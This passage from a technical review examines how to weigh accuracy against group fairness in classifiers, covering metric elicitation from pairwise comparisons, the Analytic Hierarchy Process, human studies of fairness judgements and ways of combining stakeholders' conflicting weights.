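Gupta and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated datasets and three real ones, covering credit, hiring and sepsis. On German credit data, rules on the frontier for accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor choices once the researchers counted benefits. With separate rules for men and women, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility if the planner followed the Rawlsian principle, but less than 75% if the planner required the groups' benefits to be equal.

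They also found that randomising decisions near the threshold can help an egalitarian planner. They measured the share of the area between the worst and best possible outcomes that each type of rule covered. On data from the lender Home Credit, with one rule for everyone, randomising raised this share from 1% to 30%. On the sepsis data, the share stayed at 16%. For a Rawlsian planner, randomising made almost no difference on any dataset.

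All the experiments had two groups and yes-or-no decisions. On the German data, which has only 1,000 applications, the underlying model was 98% accurate in training but 72% in testing. The model's probabilities, which the method relies on, were therefore probably overconfident.

A more serious objection is that an auditor can measure error rates, but the benefits are often guesses. Gupta and colleagues took their loan figures from earlier research and chose the hiring figures partly to make the trade-off interesting. They accept that people may dispute such numbers. In the loan example, the bank could not tell from its records whether a repaid loan is worth 10 to the second group, as assumed, or 20, perhaps because its members have fewer alternatives. At 20, that group's average benefit would rise from 3.40 to 7.40, and the first group would become the worse-off one.

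Error rates share some of this problem. Accuracy is itself a measure of utility that values every correct decision equally, and a bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Some conclusions also hold for a wide range of guesses about utility. For example, if the other figures stay the same, both groups prefer equal error rates to everyone being refused as long as a repaid loan is worth more than 0.25, one fortieth of the value Gupta and colleagues assumed.

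## Can the weight be inferred from choices between pairs of classifiers?

Many people could say which of two classifiers they would rather use, even though few could say whether their λ is 0.2 or 0.4. Metric elicitation takes such choices from a person, called the judge below, and infers the measure that would explain them. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea for two classes. Hiranandani and colleagues (2020) extended it to the combined cost Ψ, which has an error weight $a_{ij}$ for each kind of mistake, a violation weight $b^{gh}_{ij}$ for each gap between groups, and the trade-off weight λ.

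### Two classes: searching for a threshold

Suppose a clinic has only two classes, low and high need, and labels a patient "high need" when the estimated probability of high need is above a threshold. A judge who thinks a missed high-need patient is four times as bad as a false alarm should want a threshold of 0.2, because at that probability the two risks balance (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). In general,

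$$\text{preferred threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

so anyone who can find the preferred threshold also knows how the judge weighs the two errors.

As the threshold rises, the clinic stops labelling some patients "high need". At first nearly all of them are false alarms, but the share who really have high need grows steadily. The judge's opinion of the classifier therefore improves up to a single peak and then gets worse, and a binary search can find the peak:

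1. The algorithm takes five thresholds, at the two ends of the range, the midpoint and the two quarter points.
2. The judge compares each neighbouring pair, which makes four comparisons.
3. The algorithm keeps a half of the range that must contain the peak, and starts again.

It represents the ratio of the two costs as an angle from 0 to 90 degrees, and the first five evenly spaced angles give thresholds of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1. The judge who wants 0.2 will prefer 0.29 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.71, so the search continues between 0 and 0.5. Narrowing the angle to 0.001 radians takes 11 rounds, or 44 comparisons. Halving the tolerance adds one round, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. They also extend the search to ratio measures such as the F1 score.

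Limited data can make the search fail even when the judge never makes a mistake, because a finite sample yields a limited number of distinct classifiers and the search stops at the nearest one. In 2019 Hiranandani and colleagues simulated judges with 28 different sets of weights on two real datasets, one with 569 cases and one with 19,020. The search missed the true weights by more than 0.02 radians for 79% of the judges on the small dataset and more than half on the large one. With the tolerance raised to 0.11 radians, it missed for 7% to 43% of the judges on the small dataset and at most 7% on the large one, depending on how they had trained the underlying model.

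### Why the method needs a sphere

With $k$ classes there are $k^2-k$ kinds of error to weigh, and no single threshold captures them all. Later in 2019 the same research group replaced the threshold with a sphere, on which each classifier is a point with one coordinate per error rate. If the judge's penalty is a weighted sum of the rates, the point with the lowest penalty is the one that lowers each rate, relative to the sphere's centre, in proportion to its weight. A judge who thinks one error is twice as bad as another will favour the point that lowers the first rate by twice as much. The algorithm describes the direction of this point by $k^2-k-1$ angles. It searches for one angle at a time while holding the others fixed, and goes through all of them four times. This gives the ratios between the weights but not their overall size.

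A sphere is useful because it has no corners, so each set of proportions has its own best point. The three-group clinic's frontier has corners. Its perfect classifier is the best choice for every λ below 0.25, so we could not tell from a judge's favourite classifier on that frontier whether their λ was 0.05 or 0.20.

The points on the sphere also have to be error rates that classifiers can reach in every group. Hiranandani and colleagues start from classifiers that ignore the patient. One that labels everyone "low need" has the same rate matrix in every group, and one that picks among the three labels at random has error rates of one third in every group. Because designers can choose randomly between classifiers, each group's attainable rates form a convex set, which contains the rates from random guessing. If the features carry enough information about need, the designer can move a short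 distance from those rates in any direction. The smallest such distance over all the groups is the radius of a sphere that every group can reach. An algorithm can estimate this radius from the data without asking the judge anything.

The stated condition for this is slightly too weak. It requires only that no two classes have the same probability for every person. But if medium-need patients looked exactly like an even mixture of low-need and high-need patients, every classifier's rates for medium need would be the average of its rates for the other two classes. The attainable rates would then form a flat slice through the six-dimensional space, which cannot contain a six-dimensional sphere.

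The sphere's radius also cannot exceed $1/(k\sqrt{k-1})$, however informative the features are. This limit is 0.24 for three classes, 0.14 for four and 0.10 for five. In a larger sphere, some points would have error rates for one class that add up to more than 1. The judge therefore compares only classifiers that are not far from random guessing. With three equally common classes and a radius of 0.2, those that treat all groups alike are right at most about half the time. The method infers the judge's weights from comparisons of these poor classifiers and assumes that the same weights apply to good ones.

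### Finding the three sets of weights

Gaps between groups enter Ψ as absolute values, which complicates the search. Raising group A's error rate widens the gap if A's rate is already the higher one and narrows it if A's rate is lower, so the effect of an extra error on Ψ changes abruptly where the two rates are equal. Each step of the method avoids this by using only comparisons in which the direction of every gap is known in advance. In those comparisons, Ψ is a plain weighted sum of one set of rates, and the sphere search works.

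The error weights come first. Both classifiers in a comparison give every group the same rates, so all the gaps are zero and

$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ are the shared rates. The factor 1 − λ scales both options equally and cannot affect the choice. In the clinic, one classifier might label 25% of high-need patients "low" and 45% of low-need patients "high", in all three groups. The other might have 40% and 30%, with all other error rates the same. A judge who picks the first is saying that calling a high-need patient "low" is the worse mistake.

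For the violation weights, some groups get a trivial classifier that gives everyone the same label. Its error rates are all 0 or 1, while the rates on the sphere lie in between, so the direction of each gap is fixed. With two groups, if the second has the trivial classifier, the cost is

$$\Psi = \sum_{i \neq j}\left[(1-\lambda)\,a_{ij}\,t^1_i \pm \lambda\, b_{ij}\right] s_{ij} + \text{constant}$$

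where $s_{ij}$ are now the first group's rates and $t^1_i$ is its share of the people in class $i$. The sign is minus wherever the trivial classifier's rate is 1, because raising the first group's rate then narrows the gap.

Suppose a clinic has two classes and two groups, each with half of the patients in each class, and the first step gave an error weight of 0.6 for overtriage and 0.8 for undertriage. The algorithm now labels everyone in the second group "low need", so that group has no overtriage and 100% undertriage. More of either error in the first group is bad in itself, but more overtriage also widens the overtriage gap between the groups, while more undertriage narrows the undertriage gap. Suppose the judge's choices show that overtriage in the first group now counts 2.83 times as much as undertriage.

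That is one equation for two unknown violation weights, so the algorithm runs the search again with everyone in the second group labelled "high need". The signs reverse, and this time undertriage counts 18 times as much as overtriage. If $x$ and $y$ are the violation weights for overtriage and undertriage, each multiplied by λ/(1 − λ), then

$$\frac{0.3 + x}{0.4 - y} = 2.83, \qquad \frac{0.4 + y}{0.3 - x} = 18$$

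The 0.3 and 0.4 are the error weights multiplied by one half, the first group's share. The solution is $x = 0.27$ and $y = 0.20$, which the algorithm rescales to 0.8 and 0.6 so that their squares add up to 1.

With three groups, the algorithm assigns the trivial classifier to two at a time. When A and B both have it, there is no gap between them, and the search finds the sum of the weights for the pairs A–C and B–C. Suppose that for one kind of error this sum is 0.5, and the other two arrangements give 0.4 for A–B plus A–C and 0.3 for A–B plus B–C. The weight for A–C is then (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3, so the weights for B–C and A–B are 0.2 and 0.1. In general, the method needs as many arrangements as there are pairs of groups, and two searches for each.

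λ comes last. Every group except the first now gets the random classifier, and the first gets rates at least as high as random guessing for every kind of error, so all its gaps point the same way. For any candidate value of λ, the algorithm can work out which point on a small sphere a judge with that λ would consider the worst. It then takes two candidates and asks the judge which of the two resulting classifiers really is worse. The cost of these points, as the judge sees it, has a single peak at the judge's own λ, so a binary search between 0 and 1 finds it.

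This search can fail even for a judge with ordinary preferences. If the judge weighs all errors equally and all gaps equally, and the first group has the same share of every class, then the worst point is the same for every λ. The comparisons then give no information about λ, and the guarantees exclude such cases.

In principle, though, the third step is unnecessary. In the two-group example, the vector of violation weights had a length of $\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.33$ before rescaling. That length equals λ/(1 − λ), so λ is 0.25. Hiranandani and colleagues discard this length when they rescale the weights and then search for λ separately. That search takes little work and could serve as a check on the earlier steps.

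### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

The guarantees allow for a judge who sometimes answers wrongly, but only on close calls. If the costs of two classifiers differ by more than a noise level $\epsilon_\Omega$, the judge always chooses correctly. If they differ by less, any answer is possible. With $q = k^2-k$ kinds of error, $m$ groups, a search tolerance ε and a sphere of radius ρ, Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the errors in the recovered weights are at most proportional to

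$$\sqrt{q}\left(\epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon_\Omega/\rho}\right) \ \text{for the error weights}, \qquad mq\left(\epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon_\Omega/\rho}\right) \ \text{for the violation weights}$$

The bound for λ is much looser because the search relies on the weights from the first two steps. It includes the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{mq\left(\epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon_\Omega/\rho}\right)}{\rho'}}$$

where $\rho'$ is the radius of the small sphere in the third step. In the three-group clinic, with ρ = 0.2, the small sphere can have a radius of at most 0.058. Even with a judge who never errs and a tolerance of 0.001, this term is 0.56 before any constant factor, and λ itself only runs from 0 to 1. The theorem establishes that the error in λ shrinks as the tolerance and the noise do, but it does not promise a usable λ at realistic settings. Evidence of accuracy has to come from experiments.

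Noise also limits how fine a tolerance makes sense. On a sphere with a radius of 0.2, a point 0.1 radians away from the best one is only 0.001 worse. A judge who cannot detect that difference cannot place the weights more precisely than to within 0.1 radians, and would be guessing in more than half of the rounds needed to reach a tolerance of 0.001. The data impose a similar limit, since estimating a single rate near one third to within 0.001 takes about 850,000 patients from one class and one group.

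People may also get easy comparisons wrong because they are tired or misread a table, a possibility the noise model rules out. The sphere searches can recover from some of these errors because they return to each angle four times. The search for λ runs only once, so an early error can discard the half of the range that contains the true value.

### Counting the comparisons

One sphere search takes $16(q-1)\log_2(\pi/2\epsilon)$ comparisons, because it uses four comparisons per halving and repeats the halvings for each of $q-1$ angles in each of four cycles. The method needs one search for the error weights, two for each pair of groups, and then $4\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons for λ. With ε = 0.001, the totals are roughly as follows.

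| Classes and groups | Error weights | Violation weights | λ | Total | Total if all pairs of groups share weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 2 groups | 170 | 340 | 40 | 550 | 550 |
| 3 classes, 3 groups | 850 | 5,100 | 40 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| 5 classes, 5 groups | 3,200 | 64,600 | 40 | 68,000 | 9,700 |

At 30 seconds each, the three-group clinic's 6,000 comparisons would take a judge 50 hours. Loosening the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.1 radians, would still leave about 2,200 comparisons. For two classes, the formula gives more comparisons than necessary, because there is only one angle and a judge who never errs would give the same answers in all four cycles. Using one cycle would reduce the total from 550 to about 170.

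Most of the comparisons are needed to find the violation weights, since each pair of groups has its own set. The last column shows the reduction in comparisons if the judge gives a gap the same weight whichever two groups it is between. One arrangement of the trivial classifiers is then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the number of groups. Assuming equal weights is often reasonable, but it excludes a judge who thinks gaps that affect a historically mistreated group matter more.

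Finding λ takes only about 40 comparisons, regardless of the number of classes and groups. A clinic that sets the error and violation weights itself could therefore elicit λ alone in an afternoon. But that λ would balance error against unfairness as the clinic weighs them, and it may not reflect the judge's views if the judge would weigh either one differently.

Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that the judge could also be a group of experts or a population of users. A website could show two classifiers to different users and count the one with more engagement as preferred, which makes thousands of comparisons feasible. But a hospital could hardly try out thousands of near-random triage systems on its patients, and engagement is a poor guide to what people think is fair. Hiranandani's dissertation, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), proposes ethicists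 or other relevant decision makers as judges of fairness. These judges would have to compare tables of rates instead of watching the classifiers at work.

### Experiments with simulated judges

All the evidence for the full method comes from simulated judges, which are formulas with randomly chosen weights. In the first experiment, Hiranandani and colleagues created 100 judges for every combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and ran the method with a tolerance of 0.001. The recovered weights were close to the true ones in every combination. On average, the error weights were recovered less accurately as the number of classes grew, and the violation weights less accurately as the number of classes or groups grew. The estimate of λ became less accurate with more groups but not consistently with more classes, possibly because mistakes in the other weights partly cancelled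 out.

They assumed a sphere with a radius of 0.2 in every case. With four or five classes, a sphere that large must include some unattainable rates. The recovery results are still a valid test of the search, since a formula can be evaluated at unattainable rates just as easily. With real classifiers, however, the options would have to be closer together and so harder to tell apart.

The second experiment asked whether the recovered weights are good enough to choose between actual classifiers. It used four datasets:

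| Dataset | People or items | Classes | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 2 | 2, by gender |
| Adult census income | 43,156 | 2 | 3, by race |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 3 | 2, by colour |
| Crime in US communities | 1,907 | 3 | 3, by race |

For each dataset, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 100 classifiers of various types, including some with fairness constraints. They ranked these by the true formulas of 100 simulated judges, by the recovered formulas and by several default formulas. One default gave equal weight to all errors and all gaps and set λ to 0.5. Some had weights in the right order of importance but with random sizes, and others combined elicited parts of the formula with fixed ones. Two more measured only error and only fairness, respectively.

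The fully recovered formulas reproduced the judges' rankings almost perfectly, and every default did worse. On the crime data, some defaults put roughly the right classifiers at the top but ordered the rest badly. Knowing the order of the weights usually helped, though not on the credit card data. Eliciting only λ and using defaults for the other two parts also did worse than eliciting all three, which supports the worry about the 40-comparison shortcut.

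These results show that the algebra and the search work when the judge follows the assumed formula exactly, but not that anyone does follow it. The comparison with defaults was also rather one-sided, because the judges' weights were random. A real judge's weights may well be closer to the defaults, and thousands of comparisons would then improve on them less.

### Squared gaps, and costs besides error

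In the original formula, a gap of 0.30 counts three times as much as a gap of 0.10, but some judges might mind large gaps disproportionately. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) replaces the absolute gaps with squared ones, so the larger gap counts nine times as much. The new formula can also multiply gaps in two different classes together, for a judge who thinks it especially bad when the same group does worse on both.

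A squared cost is curved, but it is nearly flat over a small enough region. The algorithm therefore runs the sphere search inside several small balls at different places, finds the slope of the cost in each, and works out the curvature from how the slope changes. The balls must be small enough for the flat approximation to hold, but large enough for a noisy judge to tell the options apart. The method needs no separate search for λ here, because it estimates λ from the weights it has already found.

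Hiranandani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the number must grow at least in proportion to the number of unknown weights. Their method comes close to this minimum. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.01, it took an average of 332 comparisons for two classes and two groups, 2,127 for three and three, and about 19,000 for five and five. These totals look better than those of the 2020 method partly because the tolerance is ten times looser and the formula covers only the diagonal of each rate matrix. Covering every kind of error would take on the order of $k^4$ comparisons instead of $k^2$.

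Their ranking test gives a rough idea of what happens when the assumed formula is wrong. The simulated judges used squared gaps. The researchers ranked classifiers with both the new method and the 2020 one, which wrongly assumed absolute gaps. The scores are values of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Ranking formula | Adult census income | Credit card default |
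|---|---|---|
| Elicited, squared gaps | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Elicited, absolute gaps | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| The judge's error weights only | 0.592 | 0.906 |
| Equal weights for errors and gaps | 0.376 | 0.495 |

Assuming the wrong shape for the penalty did little harm, and the weights mattered far more. But squared and absolute gaps are similar penalties, and both datasets had two classes and two groups. A judge who cared about something that neither formula includes would be a harder test.

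A deployer might also weigh properties other than fairness and accuracy, such as running cost or speed. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) include such properties in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*. Their method finds the weight of each property, and of each other class's accuracy, relative to the weight of accuracy on the first class. Each of these ratios takes a binary search of about 40 comparisons. Two classes with two extra properties took 120 comparisons, and three classes with three extra properties took 200. In both cases the recovered weights matched the true ones to two decimal places.

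The tests used only invented data, and the algorithm was given in advance a smooth trade-off curve between accuracy and each property. A designer choosing between a handful of existing models would have no such curve. The formula also has no terms for groups, which Bhateja and colleagues leave to future work. One way to add them would be to treat a single fairness violation as another cost, using any measure the clinic likes, including the largest gap. About 40 comparisons might then give its weight relative to the accuracy on one class. Nobody has tested this, and on a frontier with corners like the clinic's, many weights would lead to the same favourite classifier.

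### Using the result elsewhere, and what the formula leaves out

The elicited weights describe the judge, not the dataset, so Hiranandani and colleagues argue that designers can reuse them on other data as long as the judge believes the context and trade-offs are the same. One set of 6,000 comparisons could then be used for many hospitals or many versions of a model. The comparisons require a separate classifier for each group, but a designer could use the resulting formula to score attribute-blind classifiers too.

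The designer may have to rescale the weight before reusing it in another hospital, because Ψ depends on error rates, not on numbers of people. If a third of a hospital's patients have high need, raising the share of them labelled "low" by one percentage point affects about 3.3 of every 1,000 patients. If only 5% have high need, it affects 0.5. Ψ changes by the same amount in both hospitals, so a judge who cares about how many patients come to harm would want a different weight in the second. Adding a group or splitting a class requires entirely new weights.

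The groups must also be known in advance and must not overlap. A designer can treat each combination of sex and race as a separate group, but with ten combinations and three classes the full method would need about 77,000 comparisons. The guarantees require every error weight to be above zero, so they do not cover a judge who does not mind one kind of mild overtriage.

A more serious restriction is that Ψ cannot express demographic parity, because it compares error rates rather than the shares of each label. The three-group clinic's perfect classifier has no violation under any violation weights, so Ψ cannot represent a judge who objects to its unequal shares of "high need". It also cannot represent a judge who looks only at the largest gap, or one who wants a minimum standard for every group and is indifferent to gaps above it.

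The method would still return a complete set of weights for such a judge, because it fits the assumed formula to whatever answers it receives and doesn't test the fit. A designer could add a test by keeping some comparisons out of the fit and checking whether the recovered formula predicts them. Ideally, these would compare classifiers the clinic might deploy, since the elicitation doesn't include them.

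## Can people make these choices, and what if they disagree?

Real people may have only a rough idea of what they want, whereas a simulated judge has exact weights and applies them every time. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try metric elicitation on people. They used the simplest version, with two classes and no groups, where the only unknown was how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

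Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28 took part, and only two reported any knowledge of healthcare. Each comparison showed two classifiers side by side, with charts of how many patients out of 100 each would label correctly and incorrectly. The binary search stopped once the range for the preferred threshold was less than 0.05 wide, which takes five rounds of four comparisons. Each person then made 15 more choices between random pairs, without being told that the search was over, and the researchers checked how many of these choices the inferred formula predicted.

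| People | Missed cancer relative to a false alarm | Test choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 and 2.0 times as bad | 87% and 73% |
| 3 | 6.1 times | 87%, 100% and 100% |
| 3 | 7 times | 87%, 93% and 93% |
| 2 | 31 times | 87% and 100% |

The average was 91%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no simpler method to compare it with. Six of the ten people had almost the same weights, so using one formula for everyone, with a missed cancer counted as 6.5 times as bad, might have predicted many of the choices without eliciting anyone's weights. The highest ratios are also imprecise. Given the search's tolerance, the ratio of 31 could be anywhere from about 20 to 63.

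In interviews afterwards, all ten said that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare classifiers than to put a number on how bad each kind of error was. They also wanted to see true positive rates and a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient.

As of late 2026, no known study has inferred people's weights for a classifier with several classes and several groups. This would be much harder than in the cancer study, where two numbers describe each classifier. The three-group clinic has 18 separate error rates, so each comparison of two classifiers would involve 36. The full method would also need about 6,000 comparisons instead of 20.

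### Asking for ratios instead

An older approach is to ask people directly how much more one criterion matters than another. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, use the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. The policy maker compares two criteria at a time, says which is more important, and rates by how much on a scale from 1 to 9.

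Their example is a bank that decides on loans, using German credit data on 1,000 people. The criteria are profit, the gap in approval rates between applicants under 26 and older ones, and a weighted gap in error rates. Suppose the policy maker rates profit and the approval gap as equally important, and each as twice as important as the error gap. The ratings form a matrix, in which each row compares one criterion with all three:

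$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1 & 2\\ 1 & 1 & 2\\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

The weights are the matrix's main eigenvector, rescaled to add up to 1. With three criteria, multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives the same weights after rescaling. The cube roots here are 1.26, 1.26 and 0.63, which rescale to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An optimiser then looks for the pair of approval thresholds, one for each age group, with the best weighted total. It rejects any pair that makes one group's approval rate less than 80% of the other's, following a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

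| Priority | Weights (profit, approval gap, error gap) | Profit per applicant | Approval gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | $130 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Equal approval | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Equal error rates | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | −$250 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | $110 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The balanced policy gives up $20 per applicant to almost close the approval gap, but it slightly widens the error gap. These figures come from a test set of 200 people, of whom perhaps 40 were under 26, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real lending.

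AHP also checks whether the ratings are consistent. If profit is 9 times as important as the approval gap and twice as important as the error gap, then the error gap should be 4.5 times as important as the approval gap. A policy maker who rates the approval gap as twice as important as the error gap gets an inconsistency score of about 0.5. A score of 0 means the ratings are perfectly consistent, and a score near 1 is typical of random ratings. If the score is above 0.1, the policy maker normally has to redo the ratings.

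The consistency check needs at least three criteria. A clinic that wanted only λ would ask for one rating, of error against violation, and would have no other ratings to compare it with. Passing the check also doesn't mean the weights are right, since someone can be consistent about numbers they made up on the spot.

AHP needs far fewer questions than pairwise choices. The loan example needs three. For the clinic, AHP would need 15 ratings for the six error weights, 153 for the 18 violation weights and one for λ, a total of 169, instead of 6,000 comparisons. If every pair of groups shared the same violation weights, it would need 31 ratings instead of 2,600 comparisons.

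However, each rating is harder to give because it compares a unit of one measure with a unit of another. In the loan example, "equally important" means that $100 of profit per applicant is worth as much as reducing the approval gap by 0.1. If the designers had chosen 0.05 as the unit, the same answer would have given the gap twice as much weight.

It is unclear which method gives more reliable weights. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney cite research in which people who assigned scores directly gave different answers when asked again. They argue that AHP does better because its comparisons overlap, and they expect choices between complete options to be more reliable still, but they tested neither method on users. Interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that people are uneasy with ratios. Neither paper ran the direct test, which would be to elicit the same people's weights twice, a few weeks apart.

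### Answers depend on how the question is put

Even with a reliable method for measuring it, the weight people give to fairness over accuracy would depend on what they know when they answer. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer prediction systems for two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

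Participants thought equal accuracy was fairer when they had no information about the separate models or when those models were equally accurate. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to see the system that kept the difference as fairer. Judges might therefore put less weight on fairness if a hospital told them that triage scales rank risk less accurately for older patients.

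Guidance can also change which criterion people choose. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) ran an experiment with 109 people in Zurich about an employment agency that offers job coaching to Black and white job seekers. Half of the participants picked one of four fairness criteria. The others chose a table showing who benefits from coaching, then decided whether all job seekers deserved the same average benefit or only those who would find a job. These two answers determined their criterion.

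| What should be equal between the groups | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictions | 19 | 6 |
| Share who get coaching | 14 | 8 |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help | 17 | 31 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that the framework changed people's choices, but the design may explain much of the change. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to the third criterion, equal opportunity, so people answering at random would have ended up with it half the time. In their own test, the researchers could not distinguish the guided choices from the results expected from random answers.

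*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, asked 777 people in the US to trade accuracy against bias in health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. In the hiring version, the options ran from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect. Preferences depended heavily on the scenario, so a weight that people gave for mortgages may not suit a clinic. Using hair colour avoids the associations of race, but it may make the bias seem less serious than it would be in practice.

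Participants also tended to see unfair outcomes as inaccurate. Someone who does this may count the same harm twice when asked to weigh errors against fairness violations, and metric elicitation would then overestimate how much they care about fairness.

### How much people disagree

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement among 18 people without a background in AI. Each spent an hour with software that explained eight fairness measures for a credit model, then ranked their top three measures and set limits on unfairness.

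Demographic parity, the measure most common in research, was nobody's first choice. Seven people preferred conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who share a relevant feature such as employment. Six chose counterfactual fairness, under which changing a person's age or sex must not change the decision. Five chose consistency, meaning that similar people get similar predictions. (Two people could not decide between the last two, and both of their choices count here.)

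The limits varied just as much. Limits on differences between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, with a median of 9. If these limits were applied to parity in the three-group clinic with an attribute-aware classifier, the strictest would add 13.3 percentage points of error, the median about 7, and the loosest none. Participants saw only one credit model, so they set their limits without seeing how much a stricter limit would reduce accuracy.

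A much larger crowdsourcing study found a different split. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, had 837 US workers each make 20 choices between two hypothetical hiring models. Participants saw ten applicants, with their race, expertise and actual result, and the predictions of both models, which differed for two of the ten. The researchers then estimated how much each person valued seven measures of performance and fairness. They assumed that the chance of choosing the first model is

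$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_1 - U_2)}}$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the models' weighted scores. If the first scores one point higher, the person chooses it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Unlike the noise model in the elicitation theory, this lets people make mistakes on easy comparisons too, though less often.

Yokota and Nakao sorted the participants into five clusters. The two largest, with 89% of participants, had no particular preference about fairness. The other 92 people, in three small clusters, preferred different kinds of fairness. Two of these small clusters had a higher share of non-white participants, at 21% and 18% compared with 11% overall, but those shares amount to six people and four people. Chance can also strongly affect estimates of seven overlapping preferences from 20 choices, and some of the small clusters may simply contain people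 who answered erratically.

*Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) reports a hiring survey, with 51 responses, about principles instead of models. Its 12 statements corresponded to six definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported equal error rates and leaving sensitive attributes out of the decision, but were divided on demographic parity when groups differ in their true rates.

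People can support a principle without accepting its consequences. Someone could sincerely believe both that a classifier should be attribute-blind, meaning it does not use group membership, and that it should treat groups equally. But equalising treatment can require much more error when the classifier is attribute-blind, so that person might still reject every classifier that satisfies both principles.

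### Combining conflicting weights

People who disagree about λ may still prefer the same classifier. In the clinic with an attribute-aware classifier, everyone whose λ is between 0.25 and 0.40 has the same favourite, so they don't need to agree on a value. A designer should therefore first check whether the different weights select different classifiers.

If people disagree, the simplest remedy is to average their weights. Suppose Nadia has a λ of 0.1 and Tom has a λ of 0.6. Nadia prefers the clinic's perfect classifier, with its gap of 0.30, and Tom prefers exact parity. Their average λ is 0.35, which selects the classifier with a gap of 0.10. That classifier is the second choice of both, so they might accept it.

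Averaging can lead to a bad choice when people also disagree about which gaps matter. Suppose Nadia now has a λ of 0.8 and cares only about the gap in undertriage, while Tom has a λ of 0.1 and cares only about the gap in overtriage. The clinic can keep its current classifier or switch to one with a smaller overtriage gap and more errors.

| | Current classifier | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% | 15% |
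| Undertriage gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overtriage gap | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nadia's total | **0.100** | 0.110 |
| Tom's total | **0.120** | 0.145 |
| Total with averaged weights | 0.145 | **0.128** |

Lower totals are better, so both people prefer the current classifier. But if the clinic averages their values of λ (to get 0.45) and gives each gap half of the violation weight, it will switch to the alternative. The averaged formula combines Nadia's strong concern for fairness with Tom's choice of gap, a combination that neither of them holds. The clinic can avoid this by averaging the two people's totals instead, because an option that everyone likes less than another will always have a higher average total. Here the averages are 0.110 for the current classifier and 0.128 for the alternative.

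The result also depends on how the clinic averages people's weights. The ten people in the cancer study thought a missed cancer was, on average, 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If we first average their weights on each outcome and then take the ratio, we get 5.5. The median ratio is about 6.6. For AHP ratings, a geometric mean is the natural choice, because one person's rating of 4 and another's of 1/4 then average to 1. Their ordinary average would be 2.1.

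Voting avoids averaging numbers. If people differ only in λ, a majority vote between classifiers always has a winner, the favourite of the person with the median λ. Suppose a third person with a λ of 0.45 joins Nadia (0.1) and Tom (0.6). The majority then chooses the classifier with exact parity, although the mean λ of 0.38 would still select the one with a gap of 0.10. When people weigh several gaps differently, majority votes can form a cycle, in which the first classifier beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

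Ranking rules such as the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, always produce an order. Luo and colleagues calculated the result of giving their participants' top three measures three, two and one points. Conditional statistical parity would win with 36 points. Consistency would come second with 23 and counterfactual fairness third with 21, although more people had put counterfactual fairness first.

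Averaging and voting can both leave a minority with little or no influence, as Yokota and Nakao warn. If 11% of people wanted a λ of 0.5 and everyone else wanted zero, the average would be 0.055, and the clinic would keep its gap of 0.30, just as it would if everyone had wanted zero. This is worrying if the people in the minority are also the ones the classifier treats worse.

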